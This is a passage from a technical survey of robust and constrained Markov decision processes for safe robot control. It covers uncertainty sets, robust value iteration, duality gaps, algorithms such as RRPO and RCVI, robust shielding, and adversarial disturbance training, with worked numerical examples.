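- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum p\log(p/p_0)$.
- The Wasserstein distance is the least total of probability times distance moved.

The choice matters most for rare failures. The table gives the highest failure probability in a ball of radius 0.05 when the only outcomes are failure and success.

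| Nominal failure probability | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 7% | 5.1% | 7.8% |

A radius of 0.05 means something different for each distance, so comparisons along a row are not very informative. The zeros in the top row matter because a chi-squared or KL ball never includes an outcome that is impossible under the nominal model. If a robot never falls in the simulator, a policy trained with such a ball has no protection against falls.

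Wasserstein balls account for the distance between outcomes. Shifting the whole predicted distribution of a drone's position by 10 centimetres uses as much of the radius as shifting a tenth of the probability by a metre. This suits gusts and position errors, which are more likely to move a drone slightly than far.

Iyengar derives the radius of a KL ball from data. With $n$ observations of one state-action pair and three possible next states, a 95% confidence set has a radius of about $3/n$, or 0.03 for 100 observations. The formula is an approximation for large $n$. The 95% applies to each pair separately, so with 1,000 pairs, about 50 of the sets would miss the true distribution on average. The sets account only for sampling error. If the data come from a simulator, more data shrink the ball around the simulator's probabilities, even if those are wrong for the real robot.

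### The robust Bellman equation

If the adversary can choose a distribution separately for each state and action, from a set $\mathcal P(x,u)$, the best worst-case value satisfies

$$V(x)=\max_{u\in U}\Big\{r(x,u)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(x,u)}\sum_{x'}p(x')\,V(x')\Big\}$$

The controller moves first and the adversary responds, as in the Isaacs equation. However, the adversary chooses a probability distribution from which the next state is drawn. Rewards also add up, so a good outcome can compensate for a bad one.

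Robust value iteration starts from any estimate of $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Iyengar proves that this update, like the discounted safety update, is a contraction, so it always converges to the unique solution.

For example, suppose a drone can continue, earning a reward of 1, or brake, earning 0.5. Its next state is clear of the walls, close to a wall, or crashed, and the current estimates of these states' values are 10, 6 and 0. The table gives the intervals for the transition probabilities.

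| Action | Clear (value 10) | Close to a wall (value 6) | Crashed (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.6–0.9 | 0.05–0.35 | 0.01–0.1 |
| Brake | 0.8–0.95 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.001–0.01 |

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, describes a simple way to find the worst distribution. Every probability starts at its lower bound, and the remaining probability is then added to each state up to its upper bound, starting with the state of lowest value. For "continue", the lower bounds add up to 0.66, which leaves 0.34. Raising the crash probability to its limit of 0.1 uses 0.09. The other 0.25 raises the probability of the state close to the wall to 0.3, and the probability of the clear state stays at 0.6. The worst-case average is $0.6\times10+0.3\times6=7.8$, so with $\gamma=0.95$ the value of continuing is $1+0.95\times7.8=8.41$.

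For "brake", the same procedure gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, an average of 9.14 and a value of 9.18. The new estimate for the current state is therefore 9.18, and the drone should brake. An ordinary MDP might use the probabilities 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02 for continuing and 0.9, 0.098 and 0.002 for braking, all within the intervals. Continuing would then be worth 9.82 and braking 9.61, so the drone would continue.

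For a total-variation ball, the adversary moves probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one. For a KL ball, the minimum over all distributions reduces to a search over a single number $\lambda$:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P(x,u)}\sum_{x'}p(x')V(x')=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,e^{-V(x')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests with chi-squared uncertainty sets, however, robust value iteration needed about as many iterations as standard value iteration but took nearly twice as long with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000. Iyengar had not optimised the code and called the results preliminary.

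Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on three randomly generated problems in which the controller decides when to stop and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policies' return was about 15% lower under the estimated probabilities, but their worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policies.

### When the best policy must randomise

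The equation above relies on rectangularity. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary's choice for one state-action pair never restricts its choice for another. Under the weaker condition of s-rectangularity, choices in different states are independent, but choices for different actions in the same state can be linked.

Suppose a robot has to pick one of two corridors, and a crowd blocks the left one with probability $q$ and the right one with probability $1-q$. The designer knows only that $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot earns 100 for taking a clear corridor and 50 for taking a blocked one. If it always goes left, the worst case is $q=0.9$, which gives an expected reward of 55. Always going right has the same worst-case expected reward. If the robot tosses a fair coin, its expected reward is 75 for every $q$.

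Randomising helps because the adversary must choose $q$ before seeing the result of the coin toss. Suilen and colleagues, whose survey includes an example with the same numbers, point out that papers on s-rectangular sets often leave this assumption unstated. If the adversary could see the chosen corridor first, the guarantee would drop to 55 and randomising would not help. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst response to each action separately, so the controller gains nothing by randomising.

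In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out which policies are sufficient and how hard they are to evaluate. The table gives their results for convex sets with discounted rewards.

| Uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Computing a policy's worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | one fixed action per state | polynomial time |
| s-rectangular | fixed action probabilities per state | polynomial time |
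| general | may need randomness and memory | NP-hard |

Finding the best policy exactly is harder than evaluating one. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) proved that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time for (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities when the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

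### Why general sets are hard

General sets are difficult because one unknown number can affect many states. The adversary then cannot find the worst value state by state, since a value that hurts the controller in one state may help it in another.

Computing the worst-case value can be NP-hard, as the following example shows. Suppose each variable in a logical formula made of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", has an unknown probability between 0 and 1 of being true, and this probability is the same in every clause. The system picks a clause at random and tests its variables one after another. The controller makes no decisions and earns 1 only if the clause turns out false. The adversary can choose probabilities that make the expected reward zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Computing the worst-case value therefore determines whether the formula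 can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst-case value is NP-hard.

Some uncertainty sets between the two extremes remain tractable. In an r-rectangular set, a small number of shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines this structure with s-rectangularity, so that some states share factors and others do not. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), also cover the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which limits how often the probabilities can deviate from their nominal values. LEAP-CBF similarly limits a disturbance's total effort.

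### A robot's mass does not change between states

Rectangular sets are tractable because they let transition probabilities vary independently from state to state, but this makes them pessimistic when the unknown quantity is fixed. Suppose a robot must cross ten slopes and ten windy stretches. If it is heavy, it falls on each slope with probability 5% and on each windy stretch with probability 1%. If it is light, the probabilities are reversed. Either way, it completes the course with probability $0.95^{10}\times0.99^{10}$, or about 54%. A rectangular adversary can make the robot heavy on every slope and light in every wind, which lowers the probability to $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Treating a cart's mass as a disturbance, as in the earlier example, is pessimistic for the same reason.

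Iyengar gives a simpler example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. A rectangular model, however, lets the adversary choose a different mix for each announcement. If all 60 are green for the first, the probability of "not green" is 1/3. If all 60 are blue for the second, a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. The worst-case probability of red in the model is therefore 1/9.

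A designer can avoid this pessimism by listing complete models, one for each possible mass, and requiring the adversary to pick one at the start. Suilen and colleagues call this a multi-environment MDP. Its best policies may need memory, because the robot can work out its mass from experience. These policies are also hard to compute.

### Static and time-varying adversaries

When a system returns to the same state, a static adversary has to repeat its earlier choice of probabilities, while a time-varying one can choose again. According to Iyengar, the right model depends on how quickly conditions change. On a road network, traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction. A data network sends packets so quickly that delays may stay the same between visits.

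For an (s,a)-rectangular set, Iyengar proved that any policy that depends only on the current state has the same value whether the adversary must fix its choice once or can choose again at every visit. Against such a policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which it minimises the reward, and one of its best strategies is to make the same choice at every visit. Memory cannot improve the controller's guarantee either, because the robust policy is a best response to one particular fixed choice by the adversary. A policy with memory can still collect more reward when the true probabilities are better than the worst case.

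This equivalence fails when the same unknown affects several actions or states. Suppose a robot of unknown mass has two gaits, one suited to a light body and one to a heavy body. At each step, it falls with probability 1% in the right gait and 5% in the wrong one. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin at every step, which gives a 3% chance of falling at each step and a 4.8% chance of surviving 100 steps. If the mass is fixed and the robot can infer it from the first step, it uses the right gait from then on and survives all 100 steps about 36% of the time. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that the two adversaries can also give different values once the problem includes a limit on cost.

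A robust MDP with a time-varying adversary is a stochastic game. Suilen and colleagues describe the translation for (s,a)-rectangular sets. In each original state $x$, the controller chooses an action $u$, which leads to an extra state $(x,u)$. There the adversary picks a distribution from $\mathcal P(x,u)$, and chance draws the next original state from it. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary does not see the action, so the two players in effect move simultaneously, as in Shapley's games, and the controller may need to randomise.

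### Worst-case reward is not safety

A policy with the best worst-case return may still be almost certain to fail. For example, a robot can move slowly or fast, and its rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. Moving slowly earns 1 per step and never fails. Moving fast earns 2 per step, but the robot fails with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 at each step, and failure ends all future reward.

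Always moving slowly is worth $1/(1-0.95)=20$. If fast movement fails with probability $q$, its value satisfies $V=2+0.95(1-q)V$, so

$$V=\frac{2}{1-0.95(1-q)}$$

The worst case is $q=0.05$, which gives $2/0.0975\approx20.5$, so the robust policy chooses fast. In the worst case, its chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Even at the lowest failure rate, $q=0.01$, the chance is about 37%.

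The calculation is correct, but it measures discounted reward, not safety. Discounting gives distant rewards so little weight that doubling the immediate reward outweighs the risk of failure. The choice is also sensitive to the discount factor. At 0.96 instead of 0.95, slow is worth 25 and fast about 22.7, so the robust policy chooses slow and becomes perfectly safe. A safety filter would reject fast at either discount factor because it can lead to failure and a safe alternative exists.

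The designer could add a penalty for failure. In this example, any penalty above 1 makes slow the better choice. But the penalty needed grows as the failure probability shrinks, so no finite penalty rules out every small risk. If fast fails with a probability of 0.0001 per step, the penalty must be about 10,000 to change the decision. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot would still choose fast, and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps would be about 37%.

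### How much data a robust policy needs

In practice, the algorithm has to learn the nominal probabilities. Most theorems on this subject assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The algorithm draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the nominal probabilities, builds the uncertainty set around them and runs robust value iteration. The sample complexity is the total number of samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

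Learning in an ordinary MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1 takes about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that robustness can make learning easier or harder. The table gives their rates for two (s,a)-rectangular sets.

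| Uncertainty set | Samples needed | Compared with an ordinary MDP at $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.5 | $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\rho\,\varepsilon^2)$ | a tenth |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 20 times |

For total variation, Shi and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds at every radius, and showed that the robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one. This is because the adversary can send a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state at every step, which makes all states almost equally bad and leaves less to learn. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the values of any two states differ by less than 2, compared with up to 20 in an ordinary MDP.

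KL sets are sensitive to rare outcomes, so their sample complexity depends on $p_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero probability in the nominal model. The best earlier upper bound was about $SA/(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, even for tiny radii, where the problem is almost an ordinary MDP. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lowered this bound, and for radii below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$ its rate equals that of an ordinary MDP. At larger radii, the paper's upper and lower bounds can differ, by at most a factor of about 50 when $\gamma=0.95$ and $p_{\min}=0.001$.

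The gap closes again once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is 4.6 for $p_{\min}=0.01$. The adversary can then put all the probability on any single outcome that the nominal model allows, so only the set of possible outcomes matters. About $SA/p_{\min}$ samples are enough to see each of them, regardless of $\varepsilon$.

A real robot cannot restart from an arbitrary state. In the online setting of *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), the learner runs whole episodes in the nominal environment, and its regret is the total shortfall in worst-case value over those episodes. Learning is harder in this setting because the adversary may push the system into states that the nominal environment rarely visits. For example, a robot that almost never stumbles in training collects little data on how to recover. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization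 for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the regret of an algorithm called ORBIT grows more slowly than the number of episodes for a family of uncertainty sets that includes total-variation, chi-squared and KL balls.

These results all assume the samples come from the nominal model, and they give no guarantee if the real system lies outside the uncertainty set. The rates for generative models also grow in proportion to the number of states, so for a robot with dozens of state variables, learning algorithms have to replace the table of values with a function approximator such as a neural network.

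## Adding a safety limit to a robust Markov decision process

In the slow-fast problem, the policy with the best worst-case return could leave the robot with a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 steps. A designer can rule out such a policy by limiting harm separately from reward. A robust constrained MDP combines the uncertainty set of a robust MDP with the cost budget of a constrained MDP:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}J^r_p(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{p\in\mathcal P}J^c_p(\pi)\le b$$

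Here $J^r_p$ and $J^c_p$ are the expected discounted reward and cost under the transition probabilities $p$, and $b$ is the budget. Some papers instead require a minimum of something useful, such as battery charge, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. *TCRL* (2026) limits the worst-case cost when attacks perturb the controller's observations and each perturbation depends on earlier ones.

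### What a budget of 0.1 permits

Suppose failure has a cost of 1 in the slow-fast problem, where moving fast earns 2 per step instead of 1 but fails with a probability $q$ of up to 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected cost of always moving fast satisfies $C=q+0.95(1-q)C$. In the worst case, $q=0.05$, this gives $C=0.05/0.0975\approx0.51$. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows moving fast throughout about one run in five, since $0.1/0.51\approx0.195$, but not in every run.

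Other policies use the same budget in more dangerous ways. The three in the table all have a worst-case cost of about 0.1 and a worst-case return of about 20.1.

| Policy | Worst-case chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Always fast in 19.5% of runs, always slow in the rest | 81% |
| Fast with probability 11% at every step | 57% |
| Slow for 32 steps, then always fast | 3% |

The last policy postpones the danger until discounting has reduced its cost. All three policies earn only 0.1 more than moving slowly throughout, so an optimiser would select a policy with a 97% chance of failure for a gain of half a percent. Without discounting, the budget would cap the probability of failure at 10% over the whole run. A designer can therefore limit the probability of failure by leaving the cost undiscounted or setting the budget to zero.

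### Two worst cases at once

For an ordinary constrained MDP, the usual Lagrangian method subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward, which leaves an unconstrained MDP for any fixed weight $\lambda$. This doesn't work in the robust version, because the transition probabilities that lower the reward most may differ from those that raise the cost $c$ most.

A two-state example from Ma and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step at work and one inspection credit for every step at a service station. While at work, it can request a visit to the station. The request succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after a successful request the robot spends one step at the station before returning to work. The discount factor is 0.5. A success probability of 0.75 lowers the reward most, because the robot loses the most working time, but a probability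 of 0.25 lowers the inspection credit most.

If the robot requests a visit at every opportunity, its worst-case reward is 1.45 and its worst-case credit is 0.22, which add up to 1.68. But under any single success rate, reward and credit add up to exactly 2, because the robot earns one or the other at every step. Adding them with $\lambda=1$ and then taking a single worst case would therefore make the uncertainty appear to have no effect.

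The designer can keep the two worst cases apart and still use a weight, maximising

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J^r_p(\pi)-\lambda\Big(\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J^c_p(\pi)-b\Big)$$

for each $\lambda$ and then choosing the $\lambda$ that makes this maximum smallest. In an ordinary constrained MDP the result equals the best return within the budget, a property called strong duality, provided that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, explain that this condition is no longer sufficient in the robust problem, because the visit frequencies that policies produce under their worst-case models need not form a convex set.

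Suppose the robot must guarantee an inspection credit of 0.1. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the best one requests a visit with probability 42% at each working step, and its worst-case return is 1.727. This policy is never a solution to the weighted problem. The solution is to never request a visit when $\lambda$ is below about 2.45, and to always request one when $\lambda$ is above that. At the switching point the weighted value is 1.755, so the duality gap is about 0.03. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they require a credit of 1, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.22.

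The gap is small here, but an algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ can still swing between the two extreme policies, one of which never visits the station. Choosing between these policies at random before each run closes the gap. If the robot requests visits throughout in 45% of runs and never in the other 55%, it guarantees a credit of 0.1 and a return of 1.755. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that strong duality holds for this kind of random choice among deterministic policies. The robot then meets the limit on average over runs, but it receives no inspection in more than half of them.

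A second difficulty is that policy gradient methods can stop at a suboptimal policy even when there is no duality gap. These methods repeatedly change the action probabilities in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) constructed a problem with only two possible models, in which the direction that improves the objective under one model worsens the constraint under the other. The two directions cancel, and the algorithm stops at a policy whose weighted cost is at least 3.6 too high for $\gamma=0.95$, on a scale where the total cost can reach 20.

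### Improving the reward or the constraint, one at a time

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, or RRPO, is Ma and colleagues' way of avoiding the weight altogether. It builds on an older algorithm, CRPO, which improves a constraint whenever the policy violates one and improves the reward otherwise. Near the limit CRPO can oscillate between the two kinds of step and lose track of the best safe policy it has found. RRPO therefore also keeps a target for the return. At each iteration it estimates the worst-case value of the reward and of every constraint, and then does one of three things:

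- If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance $\delta$, RRPO takes a step that improves that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the return is more than $\delta$ below the target, it takes a step that improves the return.
- If the policy passes both tests, RRPO stores it and sets the target to its return.

In the service example, a robot that never requests visits fails the constraint test, so RRPO raises the request probability until it reaches about 42%. If the probability rises to 60%, the return falls to 1.63, below the stored target of about 1.73, and RRPO lowers the probability again. RRPO can therefore settle on the policy that solving the weighted problem misses.

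The convergence theorem assumes that the worst-case values are estimated accurately and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency under its own worst-case model. After $T$ iterations, the shortfall in return and the constraint violation are both at most of order $1/\sqrt T+c$, where $c$ is the largest total-variation distance between two models in the uncertainty set. Reducing the first term to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, but more training does not reduce the second term.

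Ma and colleagues added the term $c$ after reviewers found a mistake in an earlier version, and this term considerably weakens the result. The guarantee is loosest for large uncertainty sets, where robustness matters most. They also acknowledge that an algorithm trained on the nominal model alone should have a bound of the same form, so the theorem does not show that RRPO is safer than its non-robust predecessor.

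The experiments give better evidence for that. In a 4-by-6 grid where the robot may slip, RRPO learned a longer path away from the obstacles, while CRPO learned the shortest path, which breaks the safety limit when the ground is slippery. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06, Ma and colleagues raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, and RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust version of the Lagrangian method.

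Kitamura and colleagues avoid adding up conflicting directions by using what optimisation theorists call the epigraph form. They pick a target return $y$ and ask whether any policy can reach it within the budget:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\,y-\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J^r_p(\pi),\ \ \max_{p\in\mathcal P}J^c_p(\pi)-b\,\Big\}\ \le\ 0\,?$$

The maximum selects the requirement that the policy misses by more, and the policy gradient works only on that one. An outer loop searches for the highest achievable $y$ by bisection. Each test halves the remaining interval, so narrowing a range of 20 to 0.01 takes 11 tests. In the service example, a target of 1.70 is achievable, but 1.75 is not, because the robot could then request a visit at no more than 38% of its working steps.

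Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $1/\varepsilon^4$ evaluations of worst-case values, but they have since withdrawn the result in an erratum. Their proof treated a minimum over a set as equal to the minimum over its convex hull, which is false in general. For example, if $x$ ranges over $[-1,1]$ and $y$ must be −1 or 1, the maximum of $xy$ over $x$ is always 1, but it would be 0 if $y$ could be 0. The inner search can therefore get stuck at a policy that misses an achievable target, and the bisection then rejects that target. A policy that passes the test is still within its budget, since the test evaluates it directly, but it may be far from the best.

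The erratum also reports that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, for which the unconstrained robust problem is tractable. Any fast rate for the constrained problem should therefore be read alongside its assumptions. Satheesh and colleagues study the version with a limit on long-run average cost. They report needing on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples if some policy meets the limit by some margin, and $1/\varepsilon^6$ otherwise. They assume that under every policy the system can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent failures such as a crash. Their comparison table still includes a rate for the epigraph method.

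### Remembering how much of the budget is left

All these methods look for policies that depend only on the current state. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that such policies can be strictly worse than policies with memory. In a version of their example, a robot first passes either a customer, earning a reward of 1, or a charger, gaining one unit of charge. It then reaches a junction where it can choose either, and it must finish with at least one unit of charge. A robot that remembers its first stop chooses the other at the junction, so it always ends with a reward of 1 and one unit of charge.

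A robot without memory must choose the charger with a fixed probability. If the nominal odds at the first stop are even but the adversary can raise either probability to 0.6, the robot must pick the charger 60% of the time to guarantee an expected charge of 1. Its worst-case reward is then only 0.8. When the odds are known exactly, having no memory is no longer a disadvantage.

Ganguly and Ghosh give the controller the memory it needs by adding the remaining requirement to the state. Their algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), works backwards from the last step of an episode. For each step, state and action, it uses samples from a simulator to compute the worst-case future reward and the worst-case future contribution to the requirement. It then solves a small linear program for every combination of state and remaining requirement, maximising reward subject to the limit. The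 solution never needs to randomise between more than two actions.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, about $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice to keep the worst-case violation below $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the episode length multiplies this number by 32. KL uncertainty sets multiply it by a further $1/(\rho^2\zeta^2)$, where $\rho$ is the radius and $\zeta$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. This factor is 4 million when $\rho=0.05$ and $\zeta=0.01$.

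RCVI is guaranteed a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable by any policy that meets the requirement on every possible trajectory. This is a stricter condition than in the original problem, where the requirement only has to hold on average. A policy that meets the stricter condition may not exist. With a total-variation set, for instance, the adversary can move the system to any state with some probability, including one where the requirement cannot be met, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. Whether $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to match the best policy for the average requirement is an open question.

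If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the algorithm can also choose only actions that keep the requirement achievable from every possible next state. No trajectory then violates the requirement. This is the elimination method from control theory, applied to states that include the remaining requirement, and it does not depend on the transition probabilities.

Ganguly and Ghosh compared RCVI with four methods without memory: RRPO, the epigraph method, a robust version of CRPO, and RNPG, an earlier policy gradient method from their group. One task has a swimmer moving between six islands against a current, and the other is a randomly generated MDP with ten states. The table gives average costs and rewards in tests with randomly altered transition probabilities.

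| Method | Swimmer: cost (limit 4.5) | Swimmer: reward | Random MDP: cost (limit 15) | Random MDP: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCVI | 4.4 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| RRPO | 6.0 | 5.0 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| RNPG | 8.2 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| Epigraph | 9.2 | 14.1 | 22.8 | 20.5 |
| Robust CRPO | 11.5 | 12.8 | 24.1 | 31.2 |

RCVI was the only method to stay within both limits, which Ganguly and Ghosh had deliberately set too tight for any policy without memory. With looser limits, all five methods stayed within them and earned similar rewards, although RCVI converged fastest. Memory is therefore most useful when the limits are tight.

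### Learning against an adversary with its own policy

An uncertainty set around a nominal model does not describe an opponent who reacts, such as a driver in a busy lane who may speed up to close the gap because a merging car hesitated. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the adversary its own policy. In the notation used here, the next state is $f(x,u,d)$ plus random noise, where the controller's policy picks $u$ and the adversary's policy picks $d$. This is the control theorists' model with added noise and an unknown $f$, which the algorithm has to learn.

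Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, replaces the weighted cost with a penalty that applies only to violations. If $J^s$ is the total of the quantity that must reach at least $b$, the controller maximises its worst-case value of

$$J^r-\lambda\max\{0,\ b-J^s\}$$

where $\lambda$ is large and stays fixed. With $\lambda=30$, a shortfall of 0.1 costs 3, while a surplus earns nothing. For a policy that meets the limit against every adversary, the penalty is always zero and the expression is simply the worst-case reward. The algorithm therefore does not have to merge two different worst cases.

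After each episode, RHC-UCRL updates its model of $f$ and the error margin on its predictions. It chooses the controller's policy using the most favourable model within that margin, and the adversary's policy using the least favourable one. This optimism makes the controller try actions whose effects are uncertain, which produces the data needed to shrink the margin. But the optimism also applies to the safety limit, so early in training the controller may try a policy that is safe only if the unknown dynamics are favourable.

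Ganguly and colleagues bound the total regret and total violation over $T$ episodes. Regret is the sum of the gaps between each policy's worst-case return and the best possible, and violation is the sum of every shortfall below $b$, with no credit for a surplus in another episode. Under their assumptions, which include smooth dynamics and reliable error margins, both totals grow more slowly than $T$ when the dynamics are easy enough to learn, so the average regret and violation per episode tend to zero.

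This still permits a violation in every episode. For example, a shortfall of $5/\sqrt t$ in episode $t$ adds up to roughly 100 over 100 episodes and 1,000 over 10,000, so the total keeps growing even as the average falls from 1 to 0.1. Nothing prevents a crash in the first episode. The violation also includes only shortfalls against the adversary used in training, and a different adversary might do more harm. Ganguly and colleagues list reducing the violation to zero as future work.

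The bounds also grow exponentially with the length of an episode. If the base is 2, an episode of 20 steps multiplies them by about a million, so they are of little practical use for the two test tasks, which have much longer episodes. In the first task, the controller balanced a pole on a cart while the adversary perturbed the velocities, with a limit of 30 on the total distance from the centre. RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit and approached a reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. A version without the safety limit earned slightly less and persistently exceeded 30 from about episode 1,000. In the second task, a pendulum, the version without the limit earned more reward but remained unsafe. These tests show that the penalty works, but not that it works better than other safe methods, because the only competitor had no information about the limit.

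### Restricting actions by the probability of failure

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability of failure both during and after training. A shield restricts what the learning algorithm may do at each step, much like the safety filters built on a safety value. Unlike those filters, it allows some risk, as long as the worst-case probability of ever failing is at most a chosen level $b$.

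The first step is to compute the lowest failure probability that the controller can guarantee from each state. This function, $\beta$, equals 1 in failed states and otherwise satisfies

$$\beta(x)=\min_{u\in U}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(x,u)}\ \sum_{x'}p(x')\,\beta(x')$$

At run time the shield tracks a violation budget $y$, which starts at $b$. Whenever the policy acts, it must assign a budget $y(x')$ to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least $\beta(x')$, and their worst-case average must not exceed $y$. A failed state needs a budget of 1, so any action that might lead to failure uses up some of $y$.

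In the slow-fast problem with $b=0.1$, a fast step fails with probability at most 0.05. The budget $y'$ after a successful fast step must satisfy $0.05\times1+0.95\,y'\le0.1$, so it is at most 0.053. A second fast step reduces it to 0.0028. A third would need a budget of 0.05, so from then on the robot has to move slowly, apart from a small chance of one more fast step. The worst-case probability of failing during the two fast steps is 9.75%, just within the 10% limit. The shield would never let the robot wait 32 steps and then move fast for ever, which the discounted budget allowed.

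Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for every model in the uncertainty set. They also prove that, under some further conditions, every safe policy has a counterpart that the shield allows and that earns almost the same return. The robot's full state may be continuous, but the shield needs a finite description of what is relevant to safety.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method estimates an interval for each one from samples. Even if an event never occurs in the samples, its interval includes positive probabilities. If none of 10 samples ends in failure, the 95% interval for the failure probability extends to 31%. If none of 1,000 samples does, it extends to 0.37%. To make all the intervals correct at once with 95% confidence, the method divides the allowed 5% chance of error among them. With 1,000 transitions, each interval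 needs a confidence of 99.995%, which raises the upper end after 1,000 samples without a failure to about 1.1%. The safety guarantee then holds for the true system with 95% confidence, including during training.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield on a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. They compared it with a shield that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, which often produced high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shield met the required level whenever it could be built, and its rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could guarantee the required safety.

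Each safety estimate used only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a failure are statistically consistent with a failure rate of more than 6%, so the main support for the robust shield is its proof.

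## Training against an adversary that attacks the reward

The last two sections described uncertainty as a set of transition probabilities. For robots with dozens of state variables, researchers more often return to a disturbance $d$ and train a second neural network to choose it. In ISAACS and MAGICS, this adversary is trained to reduce the smallest safety margin. In an older line of work that grew out of H-infinity control, it is trained to reduce the total reward.

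### An adversary that pays for its energy

H-infinity control puts no limit on the size of a disturbance, but charges the adversary for its energy $d^2$. In the system $x'=x+u+d$, the controller maximises and the adversary minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(-x_t^2-u_t^2+\gamma^2d_t^2\right)$$

The controller loses reward for being away from zero and for control effort, and receives $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy that the adversary spends. (By convention this price is written $\gamma^2$. In this example $\gamma$ is not a discount factor.)

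The value of this game has the form $V(x)=-px^2$ for some number $p$, which must satisfy

$$-px^2=\max_u\min_d\left\{-x^2-u^2+\gamma^2d^2-p(x+u+d)^2\right\}$$

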